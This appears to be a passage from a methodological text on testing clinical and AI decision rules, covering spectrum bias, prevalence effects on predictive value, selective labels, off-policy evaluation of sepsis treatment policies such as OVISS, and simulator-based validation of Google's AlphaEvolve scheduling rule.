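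Automated use makes local testing both more necessary and harder. There is no physician to notice that the rule works poorly at the hospital, and acting on the rule can prevent the hospital from collecting the data needed to test it. If software cancelled the X-ray of every patient the Ottawa ankle rule cleared, the hospital would learn of a missed fracture only when the patient came back. To keep measuring sensitivity, it would have to continue X-raying a random sample of the patients the rule cleared.

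## Spectrum and prevalence: whether the test cases resemble the real ones

A rule can do well at one hospital and badly at another partly because their patients differ. The second hospital may have fewer positive cases, or its positive cases may be harder to recognise. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed diagnostic tests that physicians had welcomed and later found to be worthless. They concluded that a study can overstate a test's sensitivity and specificity if it covers too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. Later writers called this error spectrum bias.

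CEA is a substance in the blood that often rises with bowel cancer. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett (1994), in an early part of the *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, report that in the first study, CEA was high in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer and much lower in healthy people. Later studies included patients with earlier cancers and patients with other bowel diseases, and accuracy fell so far that physicians stopped using CEA for diagnosis and screening. Almost any test can tell advanced cancer from good health, but physicians need one that works in less obvious cases.

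### Fewer positive cases

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases that are truly positive. Suppose a rule has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity wherever it runs. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| Base rate | Positives caught | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 9% | 81 | 91 | 47% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

With base rate π, the general formula is

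PPV = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)).

The rule's error rates are the same in every row. Positive predictive value falls because more of the cases are negative, so a larger share of the alarms are false. Software that acted on every alarm would be right nine times out of ten in the first row and one time in twelve in the last.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect with one fixed rule on American stock index futures. To find moments when economic news moved the market, the rule flags any two-minute price change larger than ten times the typical one-second change. Official calendars show when the news actually came out. The researchers ran the rule on three sets of moments: Federal Reserve announcements, the first Friday of each month (when the government usually publishes job figures), and the working days on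 which inflation figures might appear.

| Moments checked | Number | With real news | Flagged | Flagged with real news | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve announcements | 140 | 140 | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays | 200 | 164 | 122 | 111 | 91% |
| Working days 6 to 16 | 1,569 | about 165 | 596 | 109 | 18% |

Anyone who tested the rule on the first two sets would have expected about 95% on the third. The cut-off of ten is lenient, because a price that wanders at random typically moves about √120, or 11, times as far in 120 seconds as in one second. About 36% of quiet moments therefore pass. Tests on the Federal Reserve calendar could not have revealed this, because the calendar contained no quiet moments.

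### Harder positive cases

The table also shows that the rule's sensitivity varied with the kind of news, from 90% for the Federal Reserve announcements to only about two-thirds for the others. Some kinds of news evidently move prices less clearly, just as some patients have milder disease.

Suppose a medical rule catches 98% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. If half the positive cases are severe, its sensitivity is 79%. If only one in ten is severe, its sensitivity is 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 60%, or 64%. This difference can arise even when the disease is equally common in both groups. Specificity likewise depends on the mix of negative cases, because a rule raises fewer false alarms among healthy people than among people with diseases that resemble the one being tested for.

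Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's accuracy varies between populations. Many diseases are the upper end of a continuous scale, such as blood pressure, and most mistakes concern people near the cut-off, so accuracy depends on how many people are near it. The researchers simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. When values clustered around one average, the test had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When the sick and the healthy formed separate clusters, it had 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity. They expect a test to lose sensitivity and gain specificity when it moves from hospital to general practice, because general practitioners see earlier disease and healthier people.

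Models applied to a new population do not always fit this pattern. *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression* describes a model for chronic lung disease that was built on American women in the community and then tested on women who had come to a Chinese hospital with symptoms. The disease was more common in the hospital (17% compared with 10%), so sensitivity should have risen. At the original cut-off it was only 36.9%, and referring every woman would have had a higher net benefit than using the model. The article attributes this to spectrum bias, but the hospital had 2.8 times as many cases as the model predicted, which a base rate 1.7 times as high cannot explain. The model's inputs or the definition of the disease probably differed as well.

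### What case-control sampling does to a score

A case-control study has both problems, because its base rate is artificial and it often leaves out the doubtful cases. Lijmer and colleagues (1999) and Rutjes and colleagues (2006) estimated how much this design raises the apparent accuracy of diagnostic tests, and Ban, Emparanza and colleagues (2016) did the same for clinical prediction rules in *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation*.

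All three used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)].

A rule with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9 × 9 = 81. The analyses compared studies of the same test or rule and estimated how many times larger the odds ratio was in case-control studies. The last column of the table shows the sensitivity and specificity that correspond to 81 divided by that factor, with the two kept equal.

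| Analysis | Evidence | Factor for case-control sampling (95% interval) | What a reported 90% and 90% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lijmer and colleagues | 218 evaluations of tests | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 84% and 84% |
| Rutjes and colleagues | 487 studies of tests | 4.9 (0.6–37) | 80% and 80% |
| Ban and colleagues | 287 validations of rules | 2.2 (1.2–4.3) | 86% and 86% |

The largest factor is the least certain because only five of the 487 studies compared severe cases with healthy people, and the effect was large for a test for bacterial infection but much smaller for an alcohol questionnaire. The estimate for prediction rules relies on one researcher's classification of all the studies, and when two colleagues classified a sample of 78, agreement on this feature was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.05). Random mistakes in classification would tend to hide an effect, but mistakes influenced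 by a study's results could create one. The three analyses agree on the direction of the effect, but it would be unwise to use any of the factors to correct a single study.

Ban and colleagues classified 19.2% of the validation studies as case-control, far more than earlier analyses had found among diagnostic tests. They included studies in which researchers knew the outcome before they applied the rule, which is how most tests on stored records work. In one of their examples, a small case-control study found that a set of criteria for rheumatoid arthritis had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Correcting for the study's size and design would reduce both to 81%. For a patient with a 10% risk before the test, a positive result would then mean a 32% chance of arthritis instead of 50%.

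### The choice of moments to score

Testing a rule that runs continuously also requires choosing which predictions to score, because each patient supplies hundreds of possible test cases. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applied one model, trained on the American MIMIC records, to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin and scored it in three ways. Continuous evaluation uses the prediction from every hour and treats it as a positive case if sepsis began within the next six hours. Fixed-horizon evaluation uses one prediction per patient, made six hours before sepsis began. Peak-score evaluation uses each patient's highest score.

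On the Berlin data, the AUROC was 0.67 with continuous evaluation, about the same with peak scores, and 0.61 with a fixed horizon. Fixed-horizon evaluation depends on knowing when sepsis will begin, as does the per-patient score in the Boston test of Epic's model.

Patients who never develop sepsis have no onset to count back from, so researchers have to pick a moment for them. One option is the end of the stay, when most are stable and about to leave, and so easy to tell apart from patients about to develop sepsis. Another is to give each the onset time of a randomly chosen sepsis patient. On the MIMIC data, switching to the second option lowered the fixed-horizon AUROC by 0.14 and raised the peak-score AUROC by 0.04. Longer stays give patients without sepsis more chances for a high score, and the second option removes this disadvantage for the peak-score AUROC.

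The alarm rate is more useful to a hospital than any of these figures. At a cut-off that caught 80% of sepsis cases, the model raised 0.55 alarms per hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis, or about 13 a day. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours reduced this to about three a day.

### Balanced test sets

AI developers often test on equal numbers of positive and negative cases because this gives the most information for a fixed number of labels. Such a test can measure sensitivity and specificity correctly, but its positive predictive value applies only where half of the real cases are positive. A balanced prompt, like the one in the founder-screening system, also gives the language model writing the rules no information about how rare success is.

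*LLM-AR* (2025) describes another system that uses a language model to write rules for picking founders. Its positive predictive value was 59.5% and its sensitivity 8.7% on data in which 10% of founders succeeded, while the real rate is 1.9%. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its positive predictive value at the real rate would be about 20%. That is more than ten times the success rate of picking at random, but about four of every five founders it chose would still fail.

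A very low false-positive rate limits how far positive predictive value falls when positives are rarer in use than in the test set. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested a spam filter on a balanced set and then recalculated its positive predictive value for traffic with 20%, 10% and 5% spam. The value stayed high because the filter flagged only 0.82% of legitimate messages. If such a filter catches 95% of spam, 86% of the messages it flags are spam when spam makes up 5% of traffic. If it flagged 5% of legitimate messages instead, its positive predictive value would be 95% on the balanced set and 50% on that traffic.

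Measures of fairness can also change with the mix of test cases. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tested eight methods for reducing unequal treatment when a language model predicts income from census data, running each on 512 balanced cases and 512 drawn at random. Three measures of the gap between groups were 138%, 50% and 36% larger on the random cases than on the balanced ones. Some of the increase may be noise, because a random sample of 512 contains only about twenty high-earning women.

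*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends judging AI models that label text by the average of their sensitivity and specificity, because accuracy, positive predictive value and F1 all change with the base rate. This makes sense for comparing two such models, but balanced accuracy is little help in deciding whether to act on a flag, since the rule in the first table has a balanced accuracy of 90% in every row.

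### Curated cases and missing ambiguous ones

Benchmark builders also choose cases for their clarity. *CaseScope* (2026) tests AI models on pathology images from a teaching library and published atlases. It acknowledges that these images were chosen to illustrate a disease, so they are easier than the slides a pathologist has to search. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* similarly notes that vendors' X-ray collections may contain more obvious disease and better images than a screening programme would. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) has the opposite bias because it deliberately uses 50 difficult cases, so a low score probably understates how a model would do on routine scans.

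Published cases can also inflate test results, because the reference data may include information from the same cases. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured this effect in programs that diagnose rare diseases by comparing a patient's symptoms with a database of each disease's symptoms. The test patients come from published case reports, and the database's curators add symptoms from the same reports. A program scores 1 if it ranks the right disease first, ½ if second, and so on. For 991 patients, the average score was 0.26 before the database cited the patient's report and 0.84 afterwards. When everything citing the report was removed from the later database, the average fell to 0.05.

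The removal also deleted facts that other publications supported, so 0.05 is probably too low. Even so, most of the 0.84 came from the published report about the patient, and a new patient at a clinic has no such report.

Dropping disputed cases also makes a test easier, and this is harder to notice. *UrduMMLU*, a 2026 benchmark of exam questions in Urdu, removed 3,106 of 17,565 questions, about half of them because annotators disagreed on the answer. This is reasonable for an exam, where each question needs one right answer, but a rule in use also receives the disputed cases. Annotators disagreed on 10% of the questions they could answer. At that rate, a rule that is right on 95% of clear cases and half of disputed ones would be 90.5% accurate in use, so its error rate would be 9.5%, almost double the 5% the test showed.

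*A global log for medical AI* (2025) gives a clinical example. An earlier study of intensive care predictions found that how often staff took measurements mattered little. That study had excluded moments with no blood pressure or lactate value as ambiguous, which is when the last result is out of date. Records from live use showed a much larger effect. Risk scores fell as the data became outdated, which a clinician could easily have mistaken for recovery.

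### Labels that depend on past decisions

Some cases are missing because nobody learned the outcome. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants one. If its officers always refused people with irregular incomes, the records contain no outcomes for them. A new rule can score well on those records and then be used to approve such applicants, even though nobody has tested it on them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

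A study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, shows how much the missing outcomes can matter. Physicians confirmed the diagnosis with angiography, an invasive X-ray of the blood vessels. According to Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, 92% of patients with suspicious scans had an angiogram, compared with 69% of those with reassuring scans. The study's investigators then followed 150 patients who had reassuring scans but no usable angiogram, and none developed a clinically evident clot during a year without treatment.

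When scans showing a high or intermediate probability of a clot were counted as positive, specificity was 52% among patients with angiograms and 63% once the 150 were included. Sensitivity was 82% in both calculations. In other studies sensitivity is distorted more, because patients whom the test wrongly cleared go home unchecked and are not counted.

Many developers avoid gaps in their data by treating untested patients as healthy. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the records then don't distinguish findings nobody looked for from findings a clinician ruled out. The Berlin sepsis labels had a similar problem because they depended on treatment. The researchers had no laboratory cultures, so they counted patients as having sepsis only if they had received at least three days of antibiotics. A patient with unrecognised sepsis would count as negative, and an alert for that patient would count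 as a false alarm.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is consecutive sampling, or testing the rule on every case that arrives during a set period. Rutjes and colleagues found odds ratios 1.5 times larger in studies that did not take patients consecutively, but the other two analyses found no clear effect. Even consecutive hospital patients don't represent general practice, because general practitioners chose which patients to refer.

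Consecutive sampling requires many cases when outcomes are rare. At a success rate of 1.9%, it takes about 5,300 founders to find 100 successes. Developers can label fewer cases by checking every case the rule flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a rule flags 500 of 10,000 cases and an expert checks those plus a random 500 of the other 9,500. Each case in the random sample then represents 19 unflagged cases. If the expert finds two missed positives in that sample, the estimated total is 38, but the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 137.

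Researchers can also report results by subgroup, so readers can work out the sensitivity for their own mix of cases. *A global log for medical AI* found that an intensive care model's AUROC for respiratory failure was 0.97 in patients under 50 and 0.82 in those 65 or over, a difference that a single average would hide. Each subgroup needs enough positive cases, and severity is often known only after the diagnosis.

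The easiest remedy is to recalculate positive predictive value for the real base rate. Huang and colleagues did this and predicted 17.7% for the working days, close to the measured 18.3%. But they took sensitivity from the working days themselves and could derive the false-positive rate from the mathematics of random prices. A developer who had to estimate that rate from the 36 quiet Fridays, 11 of which the rule flagged, could have predicted a positive predictive value anywhere from about 14% to 32%.

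Adjusting a test's results to a new base rate also leaves the mix of test cases unchanged. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a physician choosing a test for bacterial throat and nose infections in a practice where 10% of patients with symptoms are infected. A case-control study that compared infected patients from a specialist clinic with orthopaedic patients reported 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. A study in the general population found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. At the practice's base rate, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection according to the first study and 50% according to the second.

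Weighting cannot supply missing outcomes either. To find out how many people with irregular incomes would repay, the bank would have to lend to some of them.

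## Evaluation from past records: rules that recommend an action

A bank's records lack outcomes only for the applicants it refused. The records behind a treatment rule have a wider gap, because they show how each patient fared under the treatment given but not under any alternative. Off-policy evaluation attempts to estimate from such records how patients would have fared if the rule, rather than their physicians, had chosen the treatment. Developers rely on it for policies learned by reinforcement learning and, more recently, for treatments recommended by language models.

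### Confounding by indication

Septic shock is sepsis in which blood pressure falls so low that the patient needs vasopressors. Physicians start with norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin. If a rule recommends vasopressin for a patient who never received it and died, the record cannot show whether the drug would have saved that patient.

Comparing patients whose treatment agreed with the rule to patients whose treatment did not is misleading when physicians chose the treatment for a reason that also affects the outcome. This problem is called confounding by indication. For example, *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk*, a study of patients with cirrhosis, found that 33.2% of those who received vasopressin within six hours went on to need dialysis or a similar treatment, compared with 22.3% of the others (odds ratio 1.74). After the researchers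 weighted the two groups to resemble each other, the odds ratio fell to 1.37 (95% interval 0.83 to 2.26). At least part of the apparent harm therefore came from physicians giving the drug early to sicker patients. The rest may have the same cause, because weighting can balance only the patient characteristics that the hospital recorded.

Hospitals often don't record the reason for a decision. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that physicians reduce vasopressors when a patient recovers, but also when a dying patient moves to comfort care. Both decisions look the same in the data, which have no label for the goal of care. A program trained on these records can't distinguish good management from the end of treatment.

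Evaluation is harder when a rule makes a series of decisions, because each one changes the patient's condition and so affects the next decision. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, advise readers of such studies to ask whether the program had every variable that influenced the clinicians. They also advise asking how many patients the evaluation effectively uses, which is often far fewer than the study enrolled.

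### Importance sampling and the effective sample size

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate a new rule's results from old decisions. It gives extra weight to patients whose recorded treatment is what the rule would have chosen but was unusual for clinicians. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, set out the procedure:

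1. Fit a model to the records that estimates how likely clinicians were to choose each action for a patient in a given condition.
2. For each decision in a patient's record, divide the probability that the rule would choose the recorded action by the probability that clinicians would.
3. Multiply these ratios to get the patient's raw weight, *W*.
4. Divide each raw weight by the sum of all of them to get *w*, and use *w* to average the patients' outcomes.

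In symbols, for patient *i*,

To estimate the average outcome under the rule, first compute a weight *W*ᵢ for each patient record *i*. For each decision in the record, divide the rule's probability of the recorded action by the clinicians' probability of that action, then multiply these ratios together. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives *w*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ / Σ *W*, and the estimate is Σ *w*ᵢ × outcomeᵢ.

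A fixed rule assigns probability 1 to the action it recommends and 0 to every other, so a single disagreement with the recorded action reduces a patient's weight to zero. The table shows five made-up patients with two decisions each.

| Patient | Decisions that match the rule | Clinicians' probability of those decisions | Raw weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 2.5 | Survived |
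| B | 2 of 2 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 4 | Died |
| C | 2 of 2 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 40 | Survived |
| D | 1 of 2 | | 0 | Survived |
| E | 0 of 2 | | 0 | Died |

The estimated survival rate under the rule is (2.5 + 40) / 46.5, or 91%. If patient C had died, it would have been 5%. The effective sample size measures how far an estimate depends on a few patients:

effective sample size = 1 / Σ *w*ᵢ².

It equals the number of patients when all weights are equal, and it is 1 when one patient has all the weight. In this example it is 1.3.

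In long records, clinicians' actions rarely match the rule's throughout. If a rule agrees with clinicians 90% of the time in each hour, independently of the other hours, the chance of agreement throughout a 24-hour record is 0.9²⁴, or 8%, so about 800 of 10,000 patients would count toward the evaluation. Over five days the chance is about three in a million, and 10,000 records would probably contain no match. Developers can keep more patients in the calculation by giving the rule's rejected actions a small probability, but they are then evaluating a slightly different rule from the one that will run.

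In practice, effective sample sizes are often tiny. Gottesman and colleagues report an effective sample size of a few dozen for a sepsis policy tested on 3,855 patients. Volkers and colleagues trained policies to choose ventilator pressures and tested them on 1,457 patients. One policy had a high estimated value, but two patients carried 71% of the weight, which puts the effective sample size below four. They also trained 40 policies on different random splits of the same data, and 47.5% showed no improvement over clinicians. Publishing only the best of the 40 would have suggested a large gain. When they made the policies stay closer to clinicians' habits, the evaluations became more reliable, but no policy consistently beat the clinicians.

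Language-model policies have the same problem with small effective samples. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tested two versions of a policy on 500 patients. Their effective sample sizes were 2.1 and 1.9, and a single patient accounted for about two-thirds of the weight in each, even though the researchers had capped extreme ratios. The paper also cites an earlier sepsis study with an effective sample of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions. Results based on so little data change with the analyst's choices. *Position* (2024), a critique of this field, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. The scores varied with the metric and the problem setup, and random policies sometimes beat the learned ones.

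### The OVISS vasopressin rule

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), is one of the most thorough studies of this kind. They used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine. They call the resulting policy a rule, although nobody could apply it by hand. Each hour, it uses the patient's baseline characteristics and 14 current measurements to recommend whether to start vasopressin.

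*OVISS*, an appraisal on the intensive care website The Bottom Line, lists the rewards used in training. Each hour of survival added one point, and death subtracted 20. A drop in SOFA, a score of organ failure, added three points, and improvements in lactate, blood pressure or norepinephrine dose added one each.

Kalimouttou and colleagues built the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and kept 628 others from the same hospitals for internal validation. They then applied it to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals.

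| Source of external patients | Hospitals | Patients | Clinicians started vasopressin | Rule would start it | Median norepinephrine dose at start, clinicians and rule (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, Boston | 1 | 3,056 | 49% | 87% | 0.28 and 0.16 |
| eICU, nationwide | 208 | 910 | 20% | 89% | 0.68 and 0.35 |
| UPMC, Pennsylvania | 18 | 6,251 | 24% | 87% | 0.60 and 0.20 |
| All | 227 | 10,217 | 31% | 87% | 0.37 and 0.20 |

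The rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians' under importance sampling (95% interval 15 to 52). Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared hours when treatment matched the rule to hours when it did not, weighting for recorded differences between patients. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). The odds ratio was 0.47 for receiving dialysis or a similar treatment and 1.00 for receiving mechanical ventilation.

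CHEST Physician presented these results to clinicians as cause and effect, under the headline *study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, but the study analyzed past records and did not give patients vasopressin.

The published counts show that clinicians seldom followed the rule. If they all refer to the external patients, the rule recommends vasopressin for 8,884 patients, and clinicians never gave it to 6,522 of them. The other 2,362 received it, but only 338 of them started in the hour the rule recommends. For another 509 patients, neither the rule nor the clinicians started it. Treatment therefore agreed with the rule from start to finish for about 847 patients, or 8%. The article's main text gives no effective sample size.

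Kalimouttou and colleagues made several checks for confounding. One was the E-value, which is how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

When the outcome is common, researchers approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. Here the square root is 0.90, or 1.11 when inverted, which gives an E-value of 1.46. A hidden factor could explain the result if it made patients 1.46 times as likely to be treated differently from the rule and 1.46 times as likely to die. The E-value for the end of the interval nearest 1 is only 1.27. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon physicians controlled it, and either could plausibly have an effect of that size.

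They also tested for associations that should not exist. Agreement with the rule had no significant link to whether a patient died in an odd or an even hour (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This test can expose a calculation error but not confounding by indication, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd hours than in even ones. In another test, they replaced the rule with a crude one that starts vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock begins. Agreement with that rule was not associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30).

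The main result is also fragile.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death when treatment agreed with the rule |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| UPMC patients, with hospital and unit characteristics added | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Future rewards discounted by 5% an hour instead of 1% | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | No significant association |
| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | No significant association |

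On the 628 internal patients, the rule's advantage in reward was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. The two-hour analysis has fewer decisions, so its failure to reach significance doesn't prove that the rule is useless. But a real effect on survival should not depend much on how finely analysts divide the day, and other researchers could reasonably have chosen different reward weights. The Bottom Line points out that, under the original weights, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44.

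Following a quite different rule can look just as good. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and to withhold it below that dose. The OVISS rule would start vasopressin below that dose in more than half of the patients it treats. Mortality was 30.6% among the 98 patients whose care followed the protocol and 52.6% among the other 57. But the published figures imply that about 63 of the 98 followed the protocol because they never needed that much norepinephrine, while 38 of the 57 had reached the threshold, so following the protocol was partly a sign of being less ill. The association persisted after adjustment for recorded severity, but de Nadal warns that it may not be causal.

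Evidence from outside the records also gives reason to doubt a large benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). It considers the OVISS benefit larger than expected and advises caution, but allows that better timing could matter. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, concludes that how ill patients were when they received the drug mattered more than the exact timing.

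Kalimouttou and colleagues write that bedside use needs randomised trials, and one trial has since tested the broader question of whether starting vasopressin earlier helps. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reports that it found no benefit among 3,959 patients in 13 American hospitals. The description matches the VASSPR trial, whose plan appears in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*. Its 13 hospitals alternated, in random order, between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min and at one of 0.4 µg/kg/min.

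VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule, which picks a moment to treat each patient. The rule could help by selecting the right patients and the right hour. But it treats 87% of patients, so the argument for it depends mostly on timing, which no trial has tested.

### When the reward itself carries the bias

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids tiny effective samples by training a model on all the patients to predict the future reward from each condition and action. The model is then used to score the rule's choices. Where clinicians rarely took an action, its predictions are extrapolations.

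Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used this method on 44,894 stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. The policies chose among six combinations of drugs, mainly blood thinners and statins. Importance sampling was impractical because it left an effective sample of only 0.21%, or about 94 patients. The main reward was based on the patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 to 6, and one version added a penalty for getting worse in the first days. With that version, the learned policy beat the physicians by 0.0101 (*p* = 0.0002). The gain looked statistically solid but was tiny, equivalent to 0.06 points on the disability scale.

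Rhee suspected that the reward mostly measured how ill patients were on arrival. To test this, he trained another model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the reward. He corrected the penalty the same way. The gain fell to 0.0025, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.007.

This test works because the subtracted number is fixed before treatment and is the same whichever policy is used, so it cannot change the true difference between two policies. An accurate evaluation would have found the same gain with and without the subtraction. The original evaluation had evidently credited the policy with differences in how ill the patients were. The corrected reward also left out an extra penalty for death, which could account for some of the drop. Rhee's comparison using disability after one year avoids that problem, and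 its gain still fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. He estimates that the correction could have removed up to 27% of a real benefit, which is too little to explain either drop.

The original result had passed the usual check for confounding with an E-value of 18.37. That value is overstated, because Rhee divided the gain by its standard error, while the usual method divides by the spread of patients' outcomes. His main point still holds, because an E-value concerns factors missing from the data, and this bias came from severity that the hospitals had recorded. The OVISS reward could have a similar problem, since a patient with mild shock earns points for every hour survived whether or not vasopressin helps. The checks that Kalimouttou and colleagues describe do not include Rhee's correction.

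Rhee's study covers one registry of specialist hospitals that mostly follow guidelines, so any policy had little room to improve on the physicians. The study shows that the same bias can occur even with a large sample and a very small *p*-value, though not that it explains every reported gain. Rhee also found that the value estimated during a policy's training was 5 to 131 times higher than the value from fitted Q-evaluation, so developers should not report the training estimate as evidence.

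### What evidence from records can license

Past records are most useful for evaluating small changes to existing practice. If physicians already treat similar patients differently, for reasons unrelated to the patients' prognosis, the records contain a fair comparison and the effective sample is large. Gottesman and colleagues consider these methods more reliable for refining current practice than for discovering new treatments. Although a distilled rule that departs sharply from what physicians do is the most interesting to test, it is also the hardest to evaluate from past records.

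Rhee proposes an effective sample of at least 10% of patients before anyone relies on importance sampling. A developer can calculate the effective sample before looking at outcomes. If it is too small, importance sampling gives no usable estimate for the rule, favorable or unfavorable. Even with a large enough sample, the result should also hold when analysts change the time step, the reward weights and the adjustment for severity, a test that OVISS did not pass.

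Using data from more hospitals does not solve the problem either. External validation exposes a prediction rule that depends on one hospital's practices, but physicians everywhere tend to give more treatment to sicker patients. The same bias can therefore appear in every dataset and look like a consistent benefit. Studies of another timing question, whether to start vasopressors before patients with septic shock have received all their fluids, had this problem. Two large randomised trials found that starting early did not improve survival, and the review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* attributes the conflicting results of observational studies mainly to differences in severity and in definitions.

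Favourable evidence from records can justify a trial of a treatment rule. In the meantime, it can perhaps justify assistive use, in which a physician weighs the rule's suggestion against information missing from the records. It cannot justify automated use. For example, software that followed the OVISS rule would have given vasopressin to thousands of patients whose physicians had decided against it, often for reasons they did not record.

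Outside medicine, developers can sometimes collect better records. A bank could lend to a random selection of the applicants it would normally refuse and log the probability it used for each decision. Hidden reasons could not then influence those choices, and importance sampling would use the true probabilities instead of estimates. The bank would, however, lose money on some of the loans.

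## Simulation, silent running and staged release

Developers can test some decision rules by replaying past cases in a simulator. A computing job, for example, needs much the same processor time and memory whichever machine runs it, so engineers can replay old jobs and see how a new rule would have placed them. Patient records do not allow this because they cannot show how a patient would have fared under another treatment. After replay, developers can try silent running, in which the rule processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. They can then release the rule in stages, letting it act on a small share of cases while they stay ready to switch it off.

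### Google's scheduling rule

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions go into later prompts. One of its first uses was in Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if half its processors are idle. Engineers call this idle capacity stranded.

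The search started from the rule that Borg already used and ended with a short formula. Let *c* be the processor capacity a job needs divided by what the machine has free, and let *m* be the same ratio for memory. Each machine gets

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal, and to more when they differ. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores −3, because both ratios are 0.5. A machine with 20 processors and 20 gigabytes free scores −5.25. The job would leave that second machine with 16 idle processors and only 4 gigabytes of memory, so most of the processors would probably be stranded.

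During the search, a simulator scored the candidates on past snapshots of Google's jobs and machines. The engineers then tested the winner on more recent workloads that the search had not used, which is a form of temporal validation. The new rule beat the existing one, and Google deployed it in all its data centres. It has recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average, and by May 2025 it had been running for over a year. Google reports that the production measurements confirmed the simulator's results, but it gives only the production figure, so readers cannot see how closely the two matched.

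### Why replay works for data centres

Scheduling is unusually easy to test. Operators soon learn how much capacity a rule strands, and they agree that less is better. A poor placement wastes some capacity until the job ends, and going back to the old rule prevents more poor placements. Borg also limits the damage because it first excludes the machines that cannot run the job, so the formula only ranks the rest.

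Few medical or social decisions are like this. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and the founder data allowed eight years for a company to succeed. A sepsis rule has to balance deaths against side effects and staff time, and rolling back a rule doesn't help a patient who has already gone home with a blood clot. Even for computers, *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) describes it as far from trivial to build simulators of operating systems and databases that are faithful and take little compute. Simulating a patient faithfully would be much harder.

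Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a service, and customers supply the evaluator. According to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, every customer on Google's list had a number to optimise. FM Logistic, for example, shortened its warehouse picking routes by 10.4%. InfoQ warns that the search will exploit any property the evaluator fails to measure.

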